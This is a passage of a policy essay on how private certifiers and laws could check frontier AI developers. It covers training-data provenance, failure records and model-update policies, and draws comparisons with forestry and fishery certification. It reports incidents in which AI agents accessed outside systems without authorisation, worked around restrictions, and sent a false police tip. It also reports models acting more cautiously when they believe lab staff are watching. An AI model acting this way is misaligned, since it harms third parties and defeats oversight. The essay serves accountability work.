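The contracts were usually confidential and negotiated case by case, so outsiders couldn't tell what an evaluator had agreed not to examine or publish. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them. There were signs of improvement. OpenAI had published excerpts from its testing agreements, and a new group, the AI Evaluator Forum, had proposed a common standard that included disclosure of conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

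At least one evaluator, METR, gained considerably better access in 2026, when it tested four developers' internal models and then examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. METR also published the main terms of the OpenAI inquiry. That inquiry had some features of an AAL-2 audit, such as access to detailed records of an incident, but it lasted days instead of months and did not cover whether the safeguards had worked.

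Anthropic's proposal to give resident evaluators much the same access as its own risk teams would go further, since those teams presumably see the incident records that AAL-2 calls for. It is less clear whether they see a full list of training data sources.

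## Training-data provenance

A full list of training sources would probably be the hardest record for a certifier to get and to check. For each batch of data, it would include the source, the owner, the date, how the developer obtained its copy (a web crawl, a download, or a delivery from a publisher), and the legal basis for using it. It would also show how the developer filtered the data and which models it trained on the result. A licensed news archive might take one line, but a web crawl would require listing every site the crawler visited, which could run to millions.

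### Evidence against the company that keeps it

American law lets a company copy a work without permission if the copying is fair use, which depends on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, in the case that led to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books the company had bought. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of books from pirate libraries and keep them.

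Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. American law sets damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement, so damages for that many books could have ranged from $375 million to $75 billion. Authors could claim a share only if their books were on a list drawn from the libraries Anthropic had downloaded.

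Other courts have not settled the matter. The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that a second California judge found fair use in June 2025 but warned that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance.

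A developer can't know in advance which entries in its training-data record will turn out to be lawful. A company that bought its books would be glad to have the receipts. For one that didn't, the safest course is never to make a record, since destroying it once the company expects a lawsuit could bring court penalties. Under a scheme that requires provenance records, such a company would have to create the evidence as well as disclose it. The $0.75 billion estimate of this risk in the earlier Anthropic example depends on assumed odds.

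### What private schemes have obtained

The closest thing to a provenance certificate is the *Licensed Model Certification* from Fairly Trained, a non-profit. It allows four kinds of training data: material a rights holder has supplied for training under a contract, material under a suitable open licence, material in the public domain worldwide, and material the developer owns. A model whose developer relies on fair use can't qualify. The same rules cover any outside model the developer builds on and any model it uses to generate synthetic training data. The applicant must also check its suppliers' rights to the data and keep records of what went into each training run.

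Fairly Trained reviews each applicant's written submission, may ask for more information, and repeats the review every year. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. That is about 2% of what Brundage and colleagues expect the lightest audit of a frontier developer to cost, so the reviewers presumably rely on what the company tells them and don't search its servers.

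Fairly Trained started in January 2024 with nine companies that generate images, music or singing voices, and it certified its first large language model that March. An unofficial catalogue of data-licensing projects counts at least 16 certifications from the announcements, but notes that Fairly Trained's own undated list looks longer. No frontier developer was among the first nine, and none could get its main models certified without changing how it trains them. Anthropic, for example, says its crawler collects web pages freely available to anyone online. Most of the people who wrote those pages never agreed to their use in training.

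The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, relied on a label without inspections. In October 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI under which a developer must give enough detail about its training data for a "skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system, The Decoder reported. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself. The OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* argues that sharing a large dataset across borders runs into privacy law, patents, secrets and copyright, so a stricter rule would put open developers at a disadvantage against secretive ones.

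Meta gives away its Llama models and calls them open source, but they don't meet the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source AI. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reported that Meta objected to the definition. In a thread on the OSI's forum titled *Malicious compliance with the release candidate Open Source AI definition*, participants had already worked out how Meta might claim to comply. It could cite RedPajama, an outside attempt to reproduce Llama's training data, as proof that a skilled person could do so. One participant alleged that the OSI had let a drafting team with two Meta employees cancel out the votes of other teams. This is only a forum post, but it is an allegation of capture against a scheme that charges no fees.

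Meta lost very little by refusing, because Llama was free, no large buyer had promised to use only models that met the definition, and the OSI couldn't stop anyone from using the words "open source".

### What the law has obtained

Meta has since published summaries of the training data behind its newer Muse models, because the EU's AI Act requires one from every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must list the large public datasets it used, describe its private ones, name its crawlers and the period of collection, and say whether it trained on its users' data. It must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped (for a small company, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower), so an author's small website will probably not be listed. The Commission says it varied the level of detail to protect trade secrets. Open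 Future, which had campaigned for a stricter template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that providers can give the size of their data in broad ranges.

The duty applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google released major models during that year with only very brief descriptions of their training data. Shortly before enforcement began, Maynard, who collects the filings, found completed templates for eleven models from seven providers, and none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, counted 39 summaries on 7 August, and the lab had found 80 by early December. The collectors used different methods, but the increase is too large to come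 from that alone, and most developers seem to have waited until they could be fined.

The fines had less effect on the content of the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades each one for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders.

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
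| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria AI | FIBO | B+ | A+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Bria AI, which ranked near the top, was also one of the first nine companies Fairly Trained certified. Both the private certificate and the good grade went to the kind of firm that can show licences for its training data.

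In August the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary gave no information about scraped domains. No summary named any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. This suggests the omissions were deliberate, since careless companies would have named some of those sources.

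The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it couldn't find one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Surprisingly, it found none for any model from IBM or Writer, the two most open companies in the Transparency Index. The list is preliminary and the documents are hard to find, so these two may have published summaries that the lab missed. But the list suggests that a company can answer a hundred questions from researchers and still fail to publish a legally required summary.

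The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's turnover in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, its total for the year will be about $50 billion, and its largest possible fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion, the same as the book settlement. A company that expected a candid list of its training data to lead to two more such settlements would save money by paying the fine instead.

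California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the training data for any generative AI system released since January 2022, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. The act has no penalty of its own, though the state could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

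OpenAI's summary sorts the data for all its systems into broad groups: public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018. xAI's summary is much the same. An illustrator might learn from such a summary where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but California's act doesn't expressly require a list she could search for her drawings (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

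xAI objected even to this requirement and sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled its speech, was too vague, and took its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. It said its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). California replied that it wanted only general descriptions and that xAI hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued and criticised xAI for its "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, one of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November.

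A private scheme would have an advantage here, because the Constitution limits what governments can demand. A developer that had signed a certifier's contract couldn't claim that the certifier was violating its right to free speech. For now, though, nearly every large developer has provided a vague summary under the law, while only a few small ones have given Fairly Trained a fuller account, in confidence.

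### When the FSC tried to match invoices

The Forest Stewardship Council has much more experience of checking provenance, including at companies that resist proving it. Its chain-of-custody auditors visit each company and compare the certified wood it bought with the certified wood it sold. They don't routinely compare one company's sales with its customers' purchases. Preferred by Nature, which inspects companies for the FSC, explained in 2014 that a dishonest trader can invoice a customer for "certified" wood that isn't certified, then show the auditor a copy of the invoice without the claim.

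Mistakes got through the same way. A Danish company had recorded a delivery of Russian wood under a higher FSC category than it qualified for. The error was discovered only because a Russian auditor happened to see a photograph of the company's storeroom, noticed the supplier's name, and saw that the marks on the wood didn't match the supplier's certificate.

The FSC's solution was the Online Claims Platform, a website where the buyer would enter each purchase of certified goods and the seller would confirm it. A draft FSC rule would have required every certificate holder to register and link its account to its suppliers from 1 April 2014. The platform required only information that companies already recorded on paper.

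Timber and paper companies objected anyway. They feared that hackers would get hold of confidential supplier information, and wanted to know who would be liable if their data reached a competitor or a customer. They also thought the burden was out of proportion to a problem nobody had measured, and the FSC couldn't measure it without the platform. Its national offices estimated in March 2014 that as many as 75% of industry representatives opposed the platform.

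That year the FSC admitted that its system was vulnerable to false claims and that its future integrity was at risk, but said it didn't wish to force the platform on its certificate holders. Its board then made the platform voluntary. Opposition fell to an estimated 50% by July. About 250 to 300 companies were using the platform, equivalent to about 1% of the nearly 30,000 certificates. The FSC retired it in 2019 and instead offered a tool that checks the formatting of the spreadsheets companies send to their auditors.

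The gap remains, and a later motion for system-wide tracking of volumes failed. Earthsight investigators have estimated that fraudulent claims involve $10 billion to $30 billion of certified products, according to Wood Central's *Can Blockchain Stamp Out Fraud in Timber Supply Chains?* (2025). The FSC calls allegations of widespread false claims outdated and unverified, but without matching records it can't easily disprove them. In October 2025 its members passed a motion for a universal tracking system. Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025) reports that Kingfisher, B&Q's parent company, proposed it and WWF seconded it. The motion has the FSC phase in the requirement according to risk, more than eleven years after the date in the original draft.

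The certificate holders had accepted yearly inspections without much complaint, but they refused to have their records stored in one place with everyone else's. The scheme owner backed down because it needed them. An AI scheme would have few members and would need each of them even more.

The FSC has had more success with narrower demands. In its current investigation of takeaway food containers, certified companies within the investigation's scope must report every transaction, or report that they had none, and investigators look for volumes that don't match. An AI scheme could similarly ask every member for a complete account of just one kind of training data, such as books.

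### How a certifier could check a claim

Contracts are the easiest part to check, because the certifier can ask each data supplier to confirm the deal. The FSC couldn't make this kind of comparison routine. But the check doesn't cover data that had no supplier, and a supplier may have sold material it didn't own. Fairly Trained makes applicants look into whether their suppliers had the rights to what they sold, and accepts a licence from a record label or stock-image library as consent from the artists whose work it covers.

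Timber auditors can also compare volumes, since a sawmill can't honestly sell more certified wood than it took in. Copying a book doesn't use it up, so the nearest equivalent is to compare the amount of text in the declared sources with the amount in the training logs. At 100,000 words each, 500,000 pirated books come to 50 billion words, or roughly 70 billion tokens. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, those books would be only 0.7% of the total, and auditors could easily mistake the extra text for texts that the developer used more than once.

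**Crawl logs** record each web address that a crawler fetched and when. Websites keep their own visitor logs, so a certifier could check a sample of the crawl logs against them. This works only for crawlers that identify themselves, and a developer could hand over one crawler's logs and not mention another crawler. The logs also leave out data the developer got from someone else's crawl, such as Common Crawl, or from a pirate library.

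**Statistical tests** examine the model instead of the paperwork. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. A tester can measure how well the model predicts a novel and compare the result with its predictions of similar novels it can't have trained on, perhaps because they came out after its training ended. The differences are usually tiny. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that such tests barely beat random guessing in most settings.

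Even a fairly good test would struggle with a long list of titles. Suppose it flags 30% of the books a model trained on and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the developer used 100 of the books under test, the test would correctly flag about 30 of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 100 for every 10,000 unused books on the list.

| Books tested | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
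|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 999 | 3% |

A publisher can get better evidence that a model trained on its text if it prepares before publishing. It writes 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random to put on its website and keeps the others private. A model that never trained on the published sentence has a one in a thousand chance of predicting it better than all the others. But this doesn't work for books already in circulation, and a developer that cleans its data may remove an odd sentence without knowing its purpose.

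No test on a finished model can show how the developer got its copy of a training text. A scan of a novel that the company bought and a file from a pirate library contain the same words, but the difference in how they were acquired cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. A test also wouldn't find pirated books that a company downloaded but never trained on.

**Cryptographic commitments** make it hard to change the list of training files afterwards. Before training, the developer computes a short fingerprint of every file, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one is left, which it gives to the certifier. If the developer later alters, adds or deletes a file, the final fingerprint will no longer match. The developer can also prove that a particular file was on the list without showing the rest, which would suit developers that worry about competitors. For a billion files, the proof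 needs only about 30 fingerprints.

A developer can still commit to a false list of training files. To check the list, the certifier would have to repeat some of the training. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the certifier picks a stretch between two copies at random, retrains on the listed data and compares the result. If the developer used hidden data in ten of 1,000 stretches, repeating 20 would give the certifier about an 18% chance of hitting one of the ten. Repeating 100 would raise that to about 65%, but would take a tenth of the computation of the original training run. The comparison is also imprecise, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. A few pirated books would be especially hard to detect, because the developer would need very few stretches to train on them.

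## Failure records and update policies

Failures are easier to check than training data in one respect, because some of them harm people who may notice. A company has a fair chance of noticing when an AI agent breaks into its servers, while an author may never learn that a model trained on her book.

A certifier can check records of some kinds of failure more easily than others. A test result shows what a model did when somebody tried to make it misbehave, and the certifier can rerun the test. An incident happens in real use and affects someone outside the company, who may complain. A near miss does no damage, as when an agent tries to open a confidential file but the file is locked. Near misses usually appear only in the company's own logs, and the company has to search the logs to find them.

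A certifier that repeats a test could still confirm a good result that ordinary users wouldn't get, because models can behave differently depending on who they think the user is. In August 2026 the AI research lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the models thought they were talking to, Krywko reports. The effects were small on average, but the models were more cautious with people they took for AI lab employees. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do.

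### What the MSC asked fisheries to prove

Fishing has a similar problem with by-catch, the animals that boats catch unintentionally. If a crew throws a dead turtle back, nobody on shore will know. In October 2022 the MSC published Version 3 of its standard, which required much better evidence. According to the MSC, every fishery had to show that its catches were independently verified, even for the minimum score of 60. Internationally managed fisheries on the high seas also needed observers or cameras on at least 30% of their fishing operations, to show their effect on endangered species and on animals such as seabirds. They could have less coverage only if they had designed it to estimate catches precisely and credible research supported it.

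Coverage matters most for rare events. Suppose a fishery makes 1,000 trips a year and catches a rare turtle on five of them. Observers on a random 30% of trips have about an 83% chance of seeing at least one of the five. At 20% coverage the chance is 67%, and at 5% it is 23%.

Fisheries objected to the Marine Stewardship Council's Version 3.0 standard before most of them had to comply with it. SeafoodSource's *Problems with Marine Stewardship Council's Version 3.0 standard forces delay in implementation* reports that Steve Devitt, who represents five certified fisheries in eastern Canada, said one certified Canadian fishery had failed a trial assessment. He argued that it would look bad if highly rated fisheries got much worse results without changing how they fished. He also objected to a rule that damage from lost fishing gear be "demonstrably absent", which he called essentially impossible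 to prove.

The scheme owner largely agreed. MSC (2024) accepted that fisheries might be unable to supply the data, and that the government agencies managing them might not have it either. The MSC's chief executive called Version 3 "problematic and challenging to apply". Jay Lugar, its head of fisheries, admitted the MSC had not tested the standard thoroughly on real fisheries, and said he didn't want frustrated fisheries to leave. Kate O'Connell of the Animal Welfare Institute told SeafoodSource she feared the MSC was "caving to industry pressure".

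The MSC says that Version 3.1, published in July 2024, did not change the performance required of fisheries, and certifiers had to keep using the new rules on evidence. But the MSC also let fisheries keep using the older Version 2.01, until 2030 for those already certified, so most could put off the new rules for years.

The MSC is proposing to relax some of its rules. Its *Fisheries Program Revisions* sets out the changes, which are open for comment until 8 December 2026.

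| Subject | Version 3 (2022) | Proposal (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| High-seas fisheries | Independent observation of at least 30% of operations | A policy objective of at least 20%, for a score of 80 |
| High-seas fisheries using pole and line, troll or handline | The same 30% | Exempt from the 20% |
| Cutting the fins off sharks at sea | A high degree of certainty that it isn't happening | Enough information to estimate compliance, and no verifiable evidence of a breach |

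The international bodies managing these fisheries typically set a 20 per cent target already. The exemption makes some sense, since a fisher with a handline catches few turtles. But the new wording requires a policy objective, which a fishery could presumably adopt before it has the observers. MSC expects to publish the new version in September 2027. Some certified fisheries won't have to meet it until after March 2030, more than seven years after the original rule.

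AI developers couldn't make the fisheries' best objection, that the evidence didn't exist, because a developer running an agent on its own computers can keep a transcript of everything the agent does. This is like having an observer on every boat. The developer would have to object that the transcripts are confidential or that reading them all is too much work.

The proposed wording on sharks would also be a poor model for AI if a scheme borrowed only half of it, because a developer that never searched its transcripts would have no verifiable evidence of a breach. The scheme would need the other half too, and would have to cover how the developer had searched.

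### How failures came to light in 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the test setup had connected them to the real internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. The search missed some transcripts of tests that had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August, while assembling material for METR, and found that they contained a fourth incident, from January.

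Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A certifier would have been very unlikely to find them by sampling. If each incident took up one transcript, a certifier who read 100,000 at random would have had about a 1 in 1,200 chance of seeing any of the four.

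A certifier therefore has to rely on the developer's own search or run one on the developer's computers. Both options depend on AI to do the reading, and Claude might adopt the viewpoint of the agents it reviews, as OpenAI's model often did for METR.

Anthropic itself found the fourth incident, because METR was going to look. This supports the case for private inspection. An inspector who asks for complete records can bring to light a failure that neither the inspector nor the developer knew about.

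The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the institute ran the test, it didn't have to wait for Anthropic to find the problem.

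Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described further cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

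By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government wasn't told until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

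Near misses are the hardest to find examples of. The best example is in Anthropic's Risk Report from August, an account of the dangers its models pose. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the classifiers that screen use of its models. A faulty classifier may have no identifiable victim, so it's hard to see how anyone outside the company could have reported the gap.

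| Failure | Who brought it out |
|---|---|
| Three Claude break-ins during tests | Anthropic, after searching its transcripts |
| Fourth Claude break-in, from January | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR |
| Claude Mythos 5's actions on the live internet | The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic, about two months later |
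| OpenAI's 19 cases | OpenAI, mostly several months later |
| Gap in Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic, in its Risk Report |

No certifier appears in the table. Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its auditor has no duty to tell the public about a break-in. Legal action has come only after the fact, as when California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents. OpenAI has published only 19 cases, though the state may be counting differently or including later ones.

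The lawsuit also shows why voluntary disclosure may not last. It cites the breach of Hugging Face, which the companies had chosen to reveal, and a developer's lawyers will presumably conclude that publishing a failure gives the state something to sue over.

A private contract could probably do most to reduce delay. An AI scheme could set a deadline for telling the victims of an incident, just as the FSC gives suspended companies three days to tell their customers. But such a deadline normally starts on the day the developer discovers the incident, so it wouldn't speed up detection. The police in Philadelphia complained about slow detection as well as slow reporting, so a scheme would also have to specify how often a developer must search its transcripts, and for what.

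### What METR could check at Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR review its statements about risk since 2025. The reviews mostly cover test results and the conclusions Anthropic draws from them. They don't lead to a certificate, but they are the fullest public record of an outsider checking a frontier developer's claims.

The first review covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions, asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic acknowledged that some points became clear only because METR asked about them, and that the work sped up some changes in its practices. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, clearly.

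METR was much more critical in May. It reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and answer options. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which someone who read only the summary couldn't have known.

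METR nonetheless agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A pass/fail certificate would have omitted all of this and shown only "pass".

The next round covered the August Risk Report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the report but hadn't done so, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed parts of it anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

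By then Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had also signed a White House accord in which AI developers promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai's firm sells such assessments, but the objection is sound.

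With better access, METR found that the public account was slightly more reassuring than the evidence justified. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less confident. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that a factor above two seemed plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

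The public can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions, the company refused to supply the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote on 4 December, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." A scheme owner has little hope of publishing evidence that Anthropic won't show to a parliamentary committee.

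METR published everything it wrote when it had seen only a report, but it could not publish most of its best evidence when it had seen the company's internal data. Although two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, a scheme should expect something similar, because a certifier with deeper access will hold more information that the developer wants to keep private. The certifier can still expose a miscounted survey or rounding that favors the developer if the contract lets it publish its conclusions.

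### Why a certificate for a model goes out of date

METR published its last reviews of the August report on 5 November, but the report covered models only up to 15 July. The reviews therefore came almost four months after that cutoff, in a year when Anthropic was releasing new models every few months.

A yearly surveillance audit suits a forest, which changes little from one year to the next. Some schemes also allow for unexpected events, as the MSC does with its "expedited audit" (MSC 2023). But Ball says AI models change almost weekly. If a developer made 50 changes in a year, a yearly audit would examine one of the resulting versions and quarterly tests would examine four.

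Auditing every change in full wouldn't work either. Even the lightest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe take at least several weeks, so the developer would have replaced the version before the auditor finished.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking different things at different frequencies. An auditor would periodically examine in depth the things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review. Automated monitoring would check for changes in the model's behavior or settings, which can happen at any time.

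Each finding would also state the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. An auditor might report that a model refused 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks when its safety filter was on and it had no internet access. The finding would lapse if the developer retrained the model, changed the filter or gave the model internet access. A buyer could see that a certificate from March no longer covered the product it was using in June.

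This is a better design than a fixed expiry date, but it works only if someone notices that an assumption has failed. If the developer changes the filter without telling anyone, the label stays on the website even though the finding has in principle lapsed.

### AIUC-1 and quarterly retesting

AIUC-1, a standard linked to insurance for AI agents, has gone further with repeated testing than any other private scheme. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that its issuer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, METR, the Center for AI Safety and McKinsey. More than 100 security executives at large companies contributed to the standard, and Fieldguide, which sells audit software, also lists Stanford, MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and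 the law firm Orrick as development partners.

The standard has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. An applicant first undergoes technical tests, including deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave. An auditor reviews the applicant's policies and procedures once a year, and the technical tests are repeated at least quarterly.

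AIUC also updates the standard itself every quarter, according to Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited to assess companies against it. The MSC spent four years on Version 3 and will need several more to get fisheries to follow its successor. AIUC can move faster partly because its members are few and want the certificate to win customers. Its requirements may also be easier to meet, since a company can let someone test its chatbot without revealing how it works.

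AIUC's role is unusually broad. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests, while the applicant chooses the auditor and the agent to be tested. The standard doesn't define an agent, so the applicant has considerable discretion over what to submit. The insurance gives AIUC some reason to be strict, because a careless test could lead to claims. But like the MSC, it also earns more when more companies join.

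Established audit firms are joining in. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute (AICPA) now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination. A customer would get one report on the company's security controls and another on how its agent behaves under attack. The British standards body BSI also offers AIUC certification, and the Cloud Security Alliance marks certified companies in its public registry.

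*AIUC-1*, on ai-era.pages.dev, lists UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, Intercom and ElevenLabs among the known holders. UiPath's certificate, from March 2026, covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios. ElevenLabs was also a technical contributor to the standard it was certified against.

None of these companies is a frontier developer. Fieldguide explains that AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent, not just the company behind it. The tests cover the model inside the agent only indirectly, through the agent's behavior. If Intercom's agent did worse one quarter because a supplier had changed its model, the tester might well notice, but would have no right to ask the supplier what it had changed.

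AIUC could extend its reach by certifying only agents whose model supplier has promised notice of changes. The product companies would then have to get that promise from the developers. Intercom could ask, but it has much less bargaining power than the US government, which had to negotiate over its own clause on model changes.

### A silent change under each regime

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, running on a frontier developer's model, to decide 1,000 refund requests a day. When a certifier tests the agent on 1 January, it wrongly refuses one request in 1,000. On 10 February the developer alters the model without changing its name or telling anyone, and the error rate rises to one in 100, so nine more customers a day are wrongly refused. The shop saves money on each of these refusals, so it has little reason to investigate.

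| Regime | Next test | Extra wrong refusals by then |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly surveillance audit | 1 January | 2,925 |
| Yearly audit, plus a retest after each announced change | 1 January | 2,925 |
| Quarterly retesting, as in AIUC-1 | 1 April | 450 |
| Automated test every day | 11 February | 9 |

Retesting after each announced change does no better than the yearly audit here, because the developer announced nothing. Letting a finding lapse when the model changes has the same weakness unless somebody is monitoring the model for changes.

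Even a scheduled test may miss the problem. If the quarterly test includes 100 refund requests, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong refusal after the change, but it had a 10% chance before, so a single failure wouldn't prove much. A daily test of 1,000 requests would produce about one wrong refusal a day before the change and ten after it. An alarm set to go off at five wrong refusals in a day would catch the change on the first day 97% of the time and give a false alarm about once every nine months.

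The daily test takes little effort because nobody has to read anything confidential. A scheme owner or a group of customers could run one on any model the developer sells, without the developer's permission. It would catch only changes in the behaviour it measured. For example, a test of how a model handles refunds would not detect that the model had become more likely to reveal customers' addresses.

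An inspector inside the developer could check directly whether a model had changed. The developer could give its certifier a fingerprint of each released model, like the fingerprints of training files described earlier, and the certifier could make surprise visits to check that the model in use still matched. The certifier would also need the settings and filters around the model, because changing these can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same.

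An update policy would be easier to verify than either of the other records, because the certifier could compare the developer's log of changes with the notices its customers received. Neither list would be especially embarrassing or useful to a competitor. The developer would mainly give up its freedom to make changes without announcing them. Some of those changes are urgent security repairs, so a sensible rule would let the developer make them first and report them within a few days.

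## When the law stands behind a private certifier

A private scheme can put a rule about model changes in its contract, but the rule binds only the developers that sign. A government can change that by requiring developers to hire an outside inspector, rewarding those that do, or licensing the people who may inspect. The reward might be a better position in court or the right to sell to a public programme. Britain uses both a requirement and licensing for older cars, which must have a yearly test at an approved garage.

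Several American legislatures took up these ideas for AI in 2026. Most of their measures refer to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI developers.

| Measure | Duty on developers | Inspector's access | What the public can read | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
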